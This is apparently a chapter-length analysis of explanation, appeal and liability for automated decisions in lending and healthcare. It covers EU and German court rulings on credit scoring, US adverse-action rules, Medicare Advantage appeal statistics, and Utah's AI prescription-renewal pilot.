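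This favours Rudin. Patients with asthma did survive more often in the old records, so more testing on those records would not have exposed the danger. London can reply that predicting old outcomes is the wrong test for a model that will change how hospitals treat people, and that a trial of its actual use would have caught the problem. That is right, but a trial could have caught it only after putting some patients at risk, whereas reading the rules could reveal it without risk to anyone. The neural network's higher score also had some value, because a less accurate model misjudges more of the other patients.

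The better choice depends on the data and on whether anyone can observe the results. A retinal photograph has millions of pixels, none of which means much alone, so a short list of rules is unlikely to work. Specialists can also check the model's diagnoses independently, as they did in the trial of the diabetic eye system, so London's case is strong for this kind of diagnosis. Lenders have more reason to use a model whose workings they can inspect, because the facts in lending are few and readable, and lenders can't test their refusals, which harm applicants most, against later repayments. A lender that prefers a complex model should at least have to show how much accuracy it would lose with a simple one.

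### A €10 phone contract and the right to an explanation

European law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, even if the company's model is hard to explain. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-information company, rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached that result, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

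An Austrian court held that this was not enough, and a second court then had to decide what the company must tell her. That court's expert proposed disclosing her data, the formula, the value assigned to each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

The European court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets a person subject to an automated decision demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this requirement, and the complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse a failure to meet it. The court added that the Austrian judges could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual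 explanation.

If a company believes the answer contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The ruling disallowed an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

The judgment deals well with secrecy and lack of expertise. Complexity is harder, because ordering a company to explain a model doesn't make the model explainable. The company may respond with an approximation that sounds clear but is partly wrong. The Austrian customer could tell something was wrong because a glowing report was inconsistent with a refusal. Most false explanations are less obvious, and someone who can't see the formula or other people's scores depends on the regulator to find them.

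### What SCHUFA had to explain

In late 2025 the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden applied the ruling to SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit bureau. A woman had applied to TeamBank for a €5,000 loan in 2018. The bank regarded her SCHUFA score of 85.96% as a "significantly increased to high risk" and refused her. According to PPC Land, she had no record of missed payments and had met her mortgage commitments.

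The percentage itself needs explaining, because 86% would please most people in an exam but does not mean minimal risk on SCHUFA's general scale. Only a score above 97.5% does, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Credit Scoring* (Mattassoglio, 2026). Read as a probability of repayment, 85.96% implies that about one in seven such borrowers will default.

SCHUFA had sent the woman general information about the kinds of data it uses and refused to give more, citing business secrecy. The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse accepted this in 2020. The court did not. As IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026) summarises the judgment, abstract information isn't enough, and SCHUFA has to describe individually how it used her data. PPC Land reports that it must:

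- identify the data it used, including any about her neighbourhood, and explain why they help to predict repayment;
- rank the factors by their influence on her score;
- explain how changes in the data would have altered the score;
- explain why 85.96% counted as a high risk.

In the two-factor example, the court wants both the attribution and the counterfactual. SCHUFA may still keep its formula, exact weights and comparison groups secret. That is a sensible compromise, although a ranking without weights is hard to verify. SCHUFA's claim to secrecy had also become harder to defend since April 2025, when it announced a new score that consumers could calculate themselves, using 12 published criteria instead of more than 250 possible factors. If that score predicts default about as well as the old ones, it also supports Rudin's argument.

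The judgment was open to appeal, and other German courts have disagreed about the duty. In April 2025 the regional court in Bayreuth held that a credit bureau must explain which data affected a score and with what weight, and that trade secrecy was no defence (LG Bayreuth, 2025). Earlier that month, a Munich court had ruled that a bureau must explain its logic only if the case involves an automated decision as the GDPR defines it, and that it can invoke secrecy for its algorithm (LG München II, 2025). The duty to explain therefore depends largely on whether a score that a bank merely consults counts as a decision, a question the EU court had addressed in an earlier SCHUFA case.

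Companies also have duties before anyone complains. In 2022 the Swedish data protection authority fined Klarna, a payments and lending company, partly because its privacy notice listed the types of data it used without explaining which circumstances always lead to a refusal, as Mike (2026) recounts in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*. An applicant learns very little from a list of inputs. In the two-factor example, she would see "card use" and "credit history" without knowing whether more of either would help or hurt her application.

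### Reasons for refusal in the United States

US law is older and narrower. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, the notice must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them within 60 days. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

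The official commentary on Regulation B says that giving an applicant more than four reasons for denying credit is unlikely to help them. The reasons must be factors the system scored, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to repayment. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can list "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short.

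The commentary also suggests ways to choose the reasons. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. Each method is an attribution with a different reference, and the choice of reference can change the order of the reasons. When the applicant was compared with the earlier reference applicant, card use was the main reason for the refusal. When she is compared with an approved applicant who uses 60% of her limits and has 12 years of history, her card use adds only 0.6 to the log-odds and her short history adds 1.0. Two lenders with identical models could therefore honestly give her different main reasons, and one of them would direct her towards lengthening her credit history, which she can't speed up.

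In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned in a circular that lenders must give specific reasons even if they use complex algorithms, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. A second circular, in 2023, warned lenders against simply choosing the closest reason on the bureau's sample form. If a lender's model rejects an applicant because of her profession, for instance, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason. In May 2025 the bureau, under new leadership, withdrew 67 guidance documents. The duty to give specific reasons doesn't depend on the circulars, because it comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B. The circulars only explain how the bureau interprets those rules. Less guidance and less enforcement could still encourage lenders to give vaguer reasons.

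A US notice contains much less than the Wiesbaden court ordered, with no ranking the applicant can rely on and no statement of what would have changed the result. But the lender must send it within weeks to everyone it refuses, whereas the woman in Wiesbaden had to complain, sue and wait seven years.

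## How an affected person can challenge a decision

Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to have a decision re-examined and changed. An explanation alone is not enough, because a loan applicant who knows exactly why a model scored her badly has still been refused. The person has to learn about the decision, get the reasons and the record behind it, correct any wrong data, and reach a reviewer with the power to change the result. The reviewer then has to answer in time for the answer to be useful, and a successful challenge has to lead to a remedy. If 80% of the people with a good case who reach each of these six steps get past it, only about 26% complete them all.

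### A borrower and a patient

A hypothetical American borrower, like the cardholder in the FDIC's example, has a credit report that omits her card's limit. She therefore appears to have used nearly all of that limit, and a lender refuses her a loan. A hypothetical American patient, aged 76, is in hospital with a broken hip, and her Medicare Advantage insurer refuses to pay for the rehabilitation hospital her doctor has chosen.

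| Step | Borrower | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| Learning of the decision | Adverse action notice, normally within 30 days | Written notice, within 7 days of the request or 72 hours if it is urgent |
| Reasons and record | Main reasons, the name of the credit bureau, and a free report if she asks within 60 days | A specific reason, and her case file on request |
| Correcting data | A dispute with the bureau or with the bank that supplied the data | Her doctor sends the missing records |
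| Reviewer with power | The law guarantees none at the lender | A physician who took no part in the refusal, then an outside reviewer |
| Deadline | Usually 30 days for the bureau, none for the lender | 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent |
| Remedy | A corrected report and the chance to apply again | The insurer must pay for the stay |

Federal law doesn't require either notice to state whether software made the decision. The borrower's notice might list "proportion of balances to credit limits" as a reason, but she can recognise this as wrong only if she orders her credit report and notices that a card's limit is missing. If she disputes the error, the credit bureau passes her dispute to the bank that issued the card, usually as a short code. The bureau must correct or delete whatever the bank can't verify.

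A person who is denied a loan can dispute the facts in her credit report, but not how the model used them. Even if the credit bureau corrects her file, the lender has no duty to reconsider her application, though many lenders do so voluntarily. If hers won't, she has to reapply, and by then the car or apartment she wanted may be gone.

Disputes correct many credit reports. In a study published in 2012, the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, had 1,001 people check their credit reports with expert help. About a quarter found an error that might matter and disputed it, and about four in five of those disputes led to a change. For roughly one participant in 20, the correction raised their credit score enough to put them in a better risk category. Most people who receive a refusal letter, however, don't have expert help.

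The patient has a stronger right, because the physician who hears her appeal can reverse the refusal. If the insurer upholds the refusal, it must send the case to an outside reviewer without waiting for her to ask. This removes a step at which many people would give up. She can later appeal to an administrative judge, an appeals council and finally a federal court. But even the urgent procedure may take three days at each of its first two stages, while she waits in hospital and loses strength. If she goes home before the appeal is decided, she may win it too late for the care to help her.

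### What Article 22 prohibits

European law takes a different approach and restricts the automated decision itself. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Such a decision is lawful only if one of three exceptions applies:

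- It is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the organisation that controls the data.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide its own suitable safeguards. Even where an exception applies, an organisation can base an automated decision on health data or other sensitive data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. A private health insurer would therefore find it harder than a bank to automate refusals.

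The word "solely" seems to let a bank avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every refusal the software proposes. The EU's highest court considered such an arrangement in its first judgment on the article.

### Why SCHUFA's score counted as a decision

This was an earlier stage of the Wiesbaden woman's dispute with SCHUFA. She had asked SCHUFA to explain her score and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA cited secrecy and argued that it only supplied information, while its clients made the decisions. The Hesse authority rejected her complaint. When she appealed, the Wiesbaden court asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

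On 7 December 2023 the court held that it was, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on the score when it decides whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Noguera (2024), in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, reprints the judgment, which tests three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
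2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software calculated the probability without human help, and nobody disputed that this was profiling.
3. The decision must affect the person significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain how it had calculated the score. The bank might have had that duty but generally wouldn't have known how the score was calculated, so the applicant could have had a right to an explanation without being able to get one from either company.

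The Court of Justice held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it binds a company even if no customer complains. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the exceptions. The Wiesbaden court saw only one possible basis for an exception, a German statute on credit scoring. It seriously doubted that this was enough, because the statute regulates the use of scores and not their creation. The Court of Justice left the German judges to decide whether the statute was sufficient.

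### Does an employee's signature still protect the lender?

In the SCHUFA case, a bank employee made the final decision. Noguera explains that companies had generally understood this kind of human involvement to keep them outside Article 22. Since the judgment, an employee's final approval no longer keeps the company that produced the score outside Article 22 if the score in practice determined the decision.

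How much reliance is too much remains uncertain. Suppose 1,000 applicants fall below a lender's cut-off. If staff approve ten of them, the lender is close to refusing in "almost all cases", as the judgment puts it. If they approve 300 after looking at income and savings, the score is probably one factor among several. But a low override rate may mean either that staff sign whatever the software proposes or that they examine each file properly and find the score nearly always right. The court's test doesn't distinguish between the two, although the applicant gets a poor review only in the first case.

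In *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, the lawyers Boardman and Lölfing argue for a narrow reading of the judgment. In their view, it rests on a questionable premise, because credit bureaus' contracts typically tell lenders to consider other factors as well, and it doesn't cover a score to which a lender gives only moderate weight. The exclusion of such scores follows from the court's wording. The contracts are weaker support, since they don't show that lenders actually consider other factors.

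Hamburg's data protection authority read the judgment more broadly and applied it to AI systems that prepare decisions in any field. The person who decides needs expertise and enough time to question the machine's proposal, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, a summary of the authority's statement. This roughly fits the evidence that reviewers without time or extra information seldom correct the model. A bank that wants to rely on its employees' judgement would benefit from recording how long they spend on each file, what else they consult and how often they disagree with the score.

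### A refusal within a minute

In September 2025 Austria's data protection authority applied the SCHUFA ruling to KSV1870, an Austrian credit bureau. On 17 October 2023 an agent had applied online for an energy contract with Unsere Wasserkraft on behalf of a customer. Within a minute the customer received one email welcoming him and another refusing him because of his credit rating. The authority concluded that no employee could have checked the documents, queried the database, decided and written the message in that time (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025).

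KSV1870 argued that it had only sent a "simple recommendation". The supplier referred the customer to KSV1870 for questions about the score, and argued that the refusal hadn't affected him significantly because he had found another energy contract. noyb, the privacy group that represented him, complained in its announcement *Unsere Wasserkraft & KSV 1870* that the two companies were shifting responsibility for an individual review back and forth.

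When the customer complained, KSV1870 read one of his letters as a request to correct his data, rechecked his score by hand and improved it. The change came too late to help him. The supplier offered him a contract on different terms in January 2024, 12 weeks after the refusal, but he had already signed a more expensive one with a competitor.

The authority found that KSV1870 had made an unlawful automated decision. According to the privacy-law blog datenschutz-notizen, no exception applied because KSV1870 had no contract with the customer, no law authorised the decision and he hadn't consented. The authority barred KSV1870 from calculating scores on him for automated decisions without his consent, and gave it four weeks to explain the score. The order protects only this customer, although others could cite its reasoning.

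The supplier won on Article 22 because the authority accepted that its automated check was necessary for entering into a contract. It lost only on transparency, because it had told the customer nothing about the automated decision. The refusal itself was therefore unlawful only for the company that provided the score. The authority's decision was not final, and noyb (2025) expected both companies to appeal.

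The supplier had argued that it received up to 10,000 applications a month and could not have people assess them all. At five minutes each, the assessments would take about 830 hours a month, the work of five or six full-time employees. If the software refused one applicant in ten and staff checked only the refusals, they would need about 83 hours. A company of this size could therefore afford to have people review refusals, even if it could not afford to have them review every application.

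Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 on 30 September 2025 for failing to explain automated decisions, datenschutz-notizen reports. Software had refused customers' credit card applications, and the company had answered their questions with boilerplate. The fine gives companies a financial incentive to explain such decisions, but it doesn't establish whether the refusals were right or give the applicants credit cards.

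### Britain's reform and the EU's proposal

Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has since replaced it, while California and Colorado are introducing rules of their own.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Fully automated decisions | What the affected person can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | In force, amendment pending | Prohibited, with three exceptions | Human intervention, a chance to give their view and to contest |
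| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | In force since February 2026 | Generally allowed, but restricted if they use sensitive data | Information, a chance to give their view, human intervention and a way to contest |
| California's privacy regulations | Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027 | Allowed after notice | Information about the decision, and an opt-out or an appeal to a person |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Due to apply from 1 January 2027 | Allowed | Correction of wrong data and human review |

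Under the UK reform, a lender can automate refusals if it provides the safeguards, and no longer has to show that automation is necessary for a contract. The general prohibition still applies mainly to sensitive data, including health records, so the hospital that sorts patients by software alone still needs a special justification. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so a nurse who merely confirms the software's category would not make the decision a human one. UK courts may take account of the SCHUFA ruling but don't have to follow it.

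The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data laws. According to Mondaq's summary, the change would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The digital-rights association EDRi (2026) objects that automation could become the default for credit and jobs, and human intervention a formality. The EU's data protection bodies want the law to keep the prohibition in principle, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*.

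The member states have moved partway towards these critics' position. A note from their negotiators, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), still frames the rule as a prohibition with limited exceptions but accepts the Commission's looser reading of "necessary". A draft from May, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), adds that a company with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive.

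None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, and *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament should settle its own in February. Negotiations between the two can then begin. A joint draft report by two parliamentary committees largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions, according to *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (MLex, 2026).

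The proposal would make less difference in cases like the Austrian one than either side suggests. The Austrian authority already accepted the supplier's automated check as necessary, and the looser wording would make other companies more confident that they could use such checks too. A credit bureau would gain nothing, because it usually has no contract with the person it scores. Customers would also keep the right to human intervention after a refusal. EDRi's worry that this review could become a formality is therefore the more serious of its two objections, since more people would depend on it. Separate duties for credit scoring under the EU's AI Act might have helped, but lawmakers have postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*).

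### California and Colorado

California's regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions on matters such as lending, housing, jobs and healthcare. The regulations do not apply if the business involves a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. An employee who signs a refusal without reading the file would not meet this test, which is more concrete than "draws strongly" or "meaningful".

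California's rules normally require a business to let people opt out of the automated process. The business can instead offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, which is more useful to most people who have already been refused. However, the state's privacy statute exempts much of the financial data that federal law already regulates, along with credit reports and most medical records, so many borrowers and patients in California will gain little from the rules.

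Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. It would have given people the reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct their data, and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed it to June 2026, then replaced it that May with a narrower law that still lets people correct their data and still provides for human review. Nobody has yet used either state's new rights, so their effect on wrong refusals is unknown.

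### What appeal statistics prove

Medicare Advantage has had a working appeals system for decades, with published figures. KFF, a US health-policy research organisation, counted 4.1 million refusals among nearly 53 million requests for prior authorization in 2024. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals.

Appeal outcomes cover only the people who appealed, so they don't establish that about four in five of all refusals are wrong. The 90% error rate in the lawsuit over nH Predict came from the same kind of inference.

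Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 refusals, patients appeal 10%, and reviewers reverse 80% of those, deciding every appeal correctly. Then 8,000 refusals were wrong and 2,000 were right. Nobody has examined the other 90,000. If they were all right, 8% of the refusals were wrong. If they were all wrong, the figure is 98%. With a share *a* of refusals appealed and a share *r* of appeals successful, the proportion of wrong refusals lies between

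a × r and a × r + (1 − a).

The 2024 figures imply that between about 9% and 98% of refusals were wrong. Deciding appeals more accurately can't narrow that range, because it is already based on every appeal being decided correctly. More appeals would narrow it, but re-examining a random sample of the unappealed refusals would narrow it much faster. If specialists re-examined 400 of them and found 20% to be wrong, the insurer in the example would know that about 26,000 of its 100,000 refusals were wrong, give or take about 3,500.

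The inspector general of the US health department published such a check in 2022. Reviewers examined a random sample of 250 prior authorization refusals that large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019, and found that 13% of the requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below 80%, but at this scale it still affects many patients.

The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because people may appeal mainly when they have a strong case. A doctor may also add a missing scan on appeal, leading the insurer to reverse a refusal that was reasonable on the original file. For the patient, who needed the treatment, the refusal was still wrong. The sample is also seven years old and predates the current disputes about AI, so it is weak evidence about today's systems. A new sample would be far more useful than another year of appeal statistics.

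### Who doesn't appeal

Appeal rates vary widely between types of insurance. In plans sold on the federal marketplace HealthCare.gov, people appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims in 2023, and insurers reversed about 44% of the refusals that were appealed. Most of these claims were for treatment the patient had already received, so less was at stake for the patient's health than in a prior authorization case.

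Many people don't know they can appeal. In a 2023 KFF survey, only about 40% of insured adults knew they had a legal right to do so. Others are too ill, can't understand the denial letter, or have nobody to gather the records. Patients who don't appeal may pay for the treatment themselves, or go without it if they can't afford it.

Doctors often decide for their patients whether to appeal. In surveys by the American Medical Association, a common reason for not appealing is that the doctor expects to lose. Other reasons are a shortage of staff and patients who can't wait. The expectation of losing could be right even with a reversal rate of 80%, if doctors appeal only their strongest cases and would lose many of the rest.

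The error rate among unappealed refusals depends on why people didn't appeal. If they dropped hopeless cases, most of the refusals are right. If illness, language or lack of time stopped them, many of the refusals are wrong and harm the people least able to cope with them. An insurer could find out which is true by sampling unappealed refusals separately for patients with and without help from a doctor's office.

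### Appeals written by AI

A language model can do much of the work that discourages people from appealing. It can read a refusal letter, the insurer's policy and the patient's record, and draft an appeal in minutes. Claimable, a US company that offers this, charges about $40 an appeal and has advertised a success rate of around 80%. Most appeals in Medicare Advantage succeeded without such help, so a high success rate alone doesn't show that the tool improves a patient's chances. Comparing the two rates doesn't show whether it helps either, because the two groups have different plans and illnesses. No published trial seems to have randomly assigned patients to an AI-written appeal or an ordinary one.

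Success rates may be the wrong measure of how well the letters work. Suppose easy drafting raises the number of appeals in the earlier example from 10,000 to 30,000, and the share that succeed drops from 80% to 60% because people appeal weaker cases. The letters would look less effective, even though 18,000 people would win instead of 8,000.

An insurer's physicians need 5,000 hours to spend half an hour on each of 10,000 appeals. If the number of appeals rose to 30,000 and staffing stayed the same, they would have ten minutes for each. The insurer could hire more physicians, but it might also use software to summarise the appeals or propose the answers, so that a person signs one model's response to another model's letter. A letter that cites an invented study would also waste the reviewer's time and damage the patient's credibility, so the patient's doctor should check the draft before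 it is sent.

### Could a second model hear the challenge?

If one model drafts a refusal and another drafts the appeal, a third could decide the appeal. Current rules generally don't allow it to replace the human reviewer, because Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to human intervention and Medicare Advantage requires a physician to decide appeals about medical necessity. Whether an independent model would correct as many errors as a human reviewer is a separate question from whether people have a moral right to a human decision.

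An independent review is hard to achieve. Suppose an insurer has wrongly refused 1,000 patients, 500 because their records were incomplete and 500 because the first model misjudged complete records. A second model from another developer might catch 400 of the misjudgements, but if it used the same records, it would miss nearly all of the other 500 errors. Two models trained on similar data would also share some misjudgements.

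A physician who reads only the same record has the same blind spot, and may catch fewer of the misjudgements. A reviewer helps the patient by telephoning the doctor, asking for the missing scan and listening to an account that doesn't fit the form. People do this routinely when they have time, but current models can also ask questions and request documents. An insurer could compare physicians and a model on old appeals, as long as it let both ask for more information.

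A second model has a clearer advantage in cases that nobody appeals, because it can examine all of them. In the earlier example of 100,000 refusals, if 20,000 are wrong and appeals correct 8,000, then 12,000 wrong refusals remain among the 90,000 that nobody contested. A model that re-examined those 90,000 and flagged half of the wrong refusals and 5% of the right ones would send about 9,900 files to physicians, roughly as many as they already handle on appeal. Up to 6,000 more patients would then get their treatment without appealing. The model could only propose approvals, so its mistakes would take up physicians' time and cost some money but would not deprive anyone of care. An insurer has little reason to pay for such a search, since each refusal it overturns adds to the insurer's costs, so a regulator would probably have to require it.

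## Who answers for a wrong decision

An appeal can change a decision, but it doesn't settle who answers for the harm already done. People use "accountability" to mean at least four things: explaining what happened, taking the blame, paying compensation, and fixing the system so the error doesn't recur. Suppose a hospital's software clears a scan that shows a tumour, and the radiologist agrees. The family may blame the radiologist, and the hospital's insurer may pay, but only the developer can explain the error or retrain the model.

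Compensating the person harmed, disciplining staff and fixing the model are separate steps, and taking one can leave the others undone. An insurer's payment does not stop a faulty model from running, and sacking a loan officer does not compensate anyone. Who can be held responsible also depends on whether the model gave advice or made the decision.

| | When the model advises | When the model decides |
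|---|---|---|
| Clinician or loan officer | Made the decision, so attracts the blame, and a clinician may face a lawsuit | Probably never saw the case, though a clinician's name may be on it |
| Deployer | Answers for its employees, and for how it trained and staffed them | Answers for the decision itself |
| Developer | Can argue that a professional should have caught the error | Has a much weaker version of that argument |
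| Regulator | Can discipline the professional or the deployer | Can fine the deployer or stop the system, but seldom compensates anyone |

### Negligence and the physician's bind

A patient who sues a physician for negligence generally has to prove that the physician owed her a duty of care, gave worse care than a reasonably competent colleague would have given, and thereby harmed her. The comparison with colleagues, called the standard of care, creates a problem for physicians who use AI advice, because a model is most useful when it recommends something that colleagues would not have done.

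*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) argues that under current US law, a physician who gives standard care is usually safe from liability, even if the AI recommended something better. A physician who departs from standard care on the AI's advice and harms the patient may be liable. The legally safest course for physicians is therefore to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway.

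If a model's unusual recommendations are better than standard care for 80 patients in 100 and worse for the other 20, a physician who follows them all helps far more people than she harms. But each of the 20 can point to her departure from normal practice. If she ignored the recommendations, 80 patients would get worse care, yet she would have a good defence against any of them because she had followed normal practice.

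That defence may not last once most hospitals use a tool, because a competent colleague would then consult it, and ignoring its warning could become negligent. A physician today may have to guess which of these standards a court will apply several years from now.

### What mock jurors decide

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested the prediction in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). They gave 2,000 US adults a case in which a physician chose a drug dose and the patient was harmed. The case had four versions, which differed in whether the AI recommended standard or unusual care and whether the physician accepted the advice.

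When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, they did not similarly favour physicians who rejected the advice. Ordinary people thus seem more tolerant of physicians who follow AI advice than the legal analysis suggests, which would reduce the risk to physicians of following it.

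The other side looks stronger in a *NEJM AI* study by Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025). About 1,300 US adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table gives the share who sided with the patient in the lawsuit.

| What participants learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| It also missed the problem | 50% | 64% |
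| It also missed the problem, and is wrong about 1% of the scans it clears | 34% | 56% |
| It found the problem | 73% | 79% |
| It found the problem, but half of its alarms are false | 49% | 73% |

Participants judged a radiologist who overruled a correct alarm clearly more harshly than one who had no AI. When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, they were only slightly more lenient, and that difference could be due to chance. Telling participants the error rates made a large difference in the brain bleed case, but the changes in the lung cancer case were too small to be sure of.

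A radiologist who knew these results would have reason to order a follow-up test after every alarm, even if half were false. That protects her in court but means extra scans, radiation and worry for patients. Hospitals could reduce the pressure to order these tests by recording a tool's error rates before any dispute, so that a jury can see why a competent radiologist might dismiss an alarm.

Both experiments used short written cases, without expert witnesses or jury deliberation. Every patient came to harm, which makes an ignored warning look more obviously right than it would have seemed at the time. A physician made the final decision in every case, so the results don't show how jurors would treat a system that acted alone.

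Patients can also sue the hospital, for its employees' negligence or for choosing or supervising a tool badly. In the US, suing the developer is harder. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a drug or device can often meet its duty to warn by warning the physician instead of the patient. A developer whose software advises physicians can try to use the same defence, but if the software treats the patient without a physician, there is no intermediary to warn.

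### Tracing a wrong renewal in Utah

Suppose a woman in Utah takes sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure and doesn't know that her kidneys have got worse since her last prescription. Doctronic's AI renews the drug, her potassium rises to a dangerous level, and she spends a week in hospital. Nonalgorithmic reports, from the commentary by Jaiswal and colleagues, that when a physician renews a medicine wrongly, the patient has recourse to a named, licensed clinician, a medical board and an insurer. After an automated renewal, responsibility runs through five parties.

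Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy made the developer, Doctronic, "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating its prescription renewal service. Under their agreement, the state gave up only its own power to take administrative action over the renewals, and only while the company keeps to the agreement. The agreement expressly preserves every legal remedy for anyone the AI harms. A patient harmed by the AI can therefore sue, but it is unclear what they would have to prove. Stanford law professor Michelle Mello told the radio programme Marketplace that courts haven't worked out whether the company has the same responsibility as a prescribing doctor, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy that covers its AI.

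She may also have to take her claim to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Doctronic's *Terms of Service* require individual arbitration for most disputes and bar group claims, although users can opt out of both. According to Jaiswal and colleagues, the terms also cap damages and deny that the service creates a physician–patient relationship. A malpractice claim usually depends on such a relationship. To dispute the denial, her lawyer would surely quote a version of the terms from June 2026, in which Doctronic described the Utah service as one through which its physicians "provide care directly".

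In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy assures patients that a licensed physician's name is on every AI prescription renewal, so that there is "an accountable practitioner behind every order". It adds that the licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched". This is hard to reconcile with the signed agreement, in which the licensing division promises not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a physician who serves only as the named prescriber and has no contact with the patient or another provider.

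The woman could still sue that physician, since the promise covers only discipline. Her chances depend on whether the renewal took place in the first phase, when a physician would have approved her prescription personally and could explain why. Later, the physician may have reviewed only other people's requests, so it would be hard to show that he treated her carelessly. The state has changed the plan so that each group of medicines leaves the first phase separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group. Two patients who use the service on the same day could therefore have quite different claims.

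Public Citizen, a US consumer group, objects that clinicians remain liable while AI companies try to avoid equal accountability. It wants a physician to be clearly accountable for every prescription. In Utah, every prescription already has a physician's name on it. If that physician hasn't reviewed the prescription, the patient has someone to sue, but nobody has checked whether the drug is safe.

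Utah approved the pilot but is unlikely to have to pay for its failures. Doctronic has agreed to cover claims against the two state offices involved, and Utah law generally protects the state from lawsuits over licences and approvals it grants. However, the state has the most power to fix the system. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), reviewers score each disagreement between the AI and a physician for risk, and the state can change or cancel the pilot. Doctronic must also report any harm it learns of, but it may never hear of a patient who goes to hospital and doesn't connect her illness with the renewal.

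A pharmacist who dispensed ten times the usual dose could be negligent whoever wrote the prescription, but this woman's dose was normal and the pharmacist couldn't see her kidney tests. The pharmacy faces a separate risk under federal law, which treats a prescription drug as misbranded if a pharmacy dispenses it without a licensed practitioner's prescription. According to the Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*, Gerke, Parikh and Cohen raise this problem in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and also ask whether the FDA should have reviewed the system as a medical device. The state relies on the physician's name on each order to meet the practitioner requirement, and no court seems to have tested this.

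Doctronic could argue that the patient was partly at fault for failing to mention an illness or a missed blood test. In Utah, each defendant generally pays only for its own share of the fault. If the patient lost $200,000 and a jury found Doctronic 60% responsible, the physician 20% and the patient 20%, Doctronic would owe her $120,000. She would have to win against the physician to get another $40,000.

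To prove any of this, the patient needs to know what the AI asked and how it used her answers. The agreement exempts the AI from telehealth providers' usual duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients, though it requires the system to log every decision. An explanation should therefore exist, but the company holds it, and she may have to start a legal case to see it.

The state says its agreements require companies to carry insurance for AI-related harm and forbid them to disclaim liability broadly. The signed Doctronic agreement does neither. The missing insurance requirement may be harmless in practice because the company has insurance. The missing ban on broad disclaimers matters more, given what Jaiswal and colleagues found in the company's terms, and the state could add one with a one-page amendment.

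### Banks, their models and their managers

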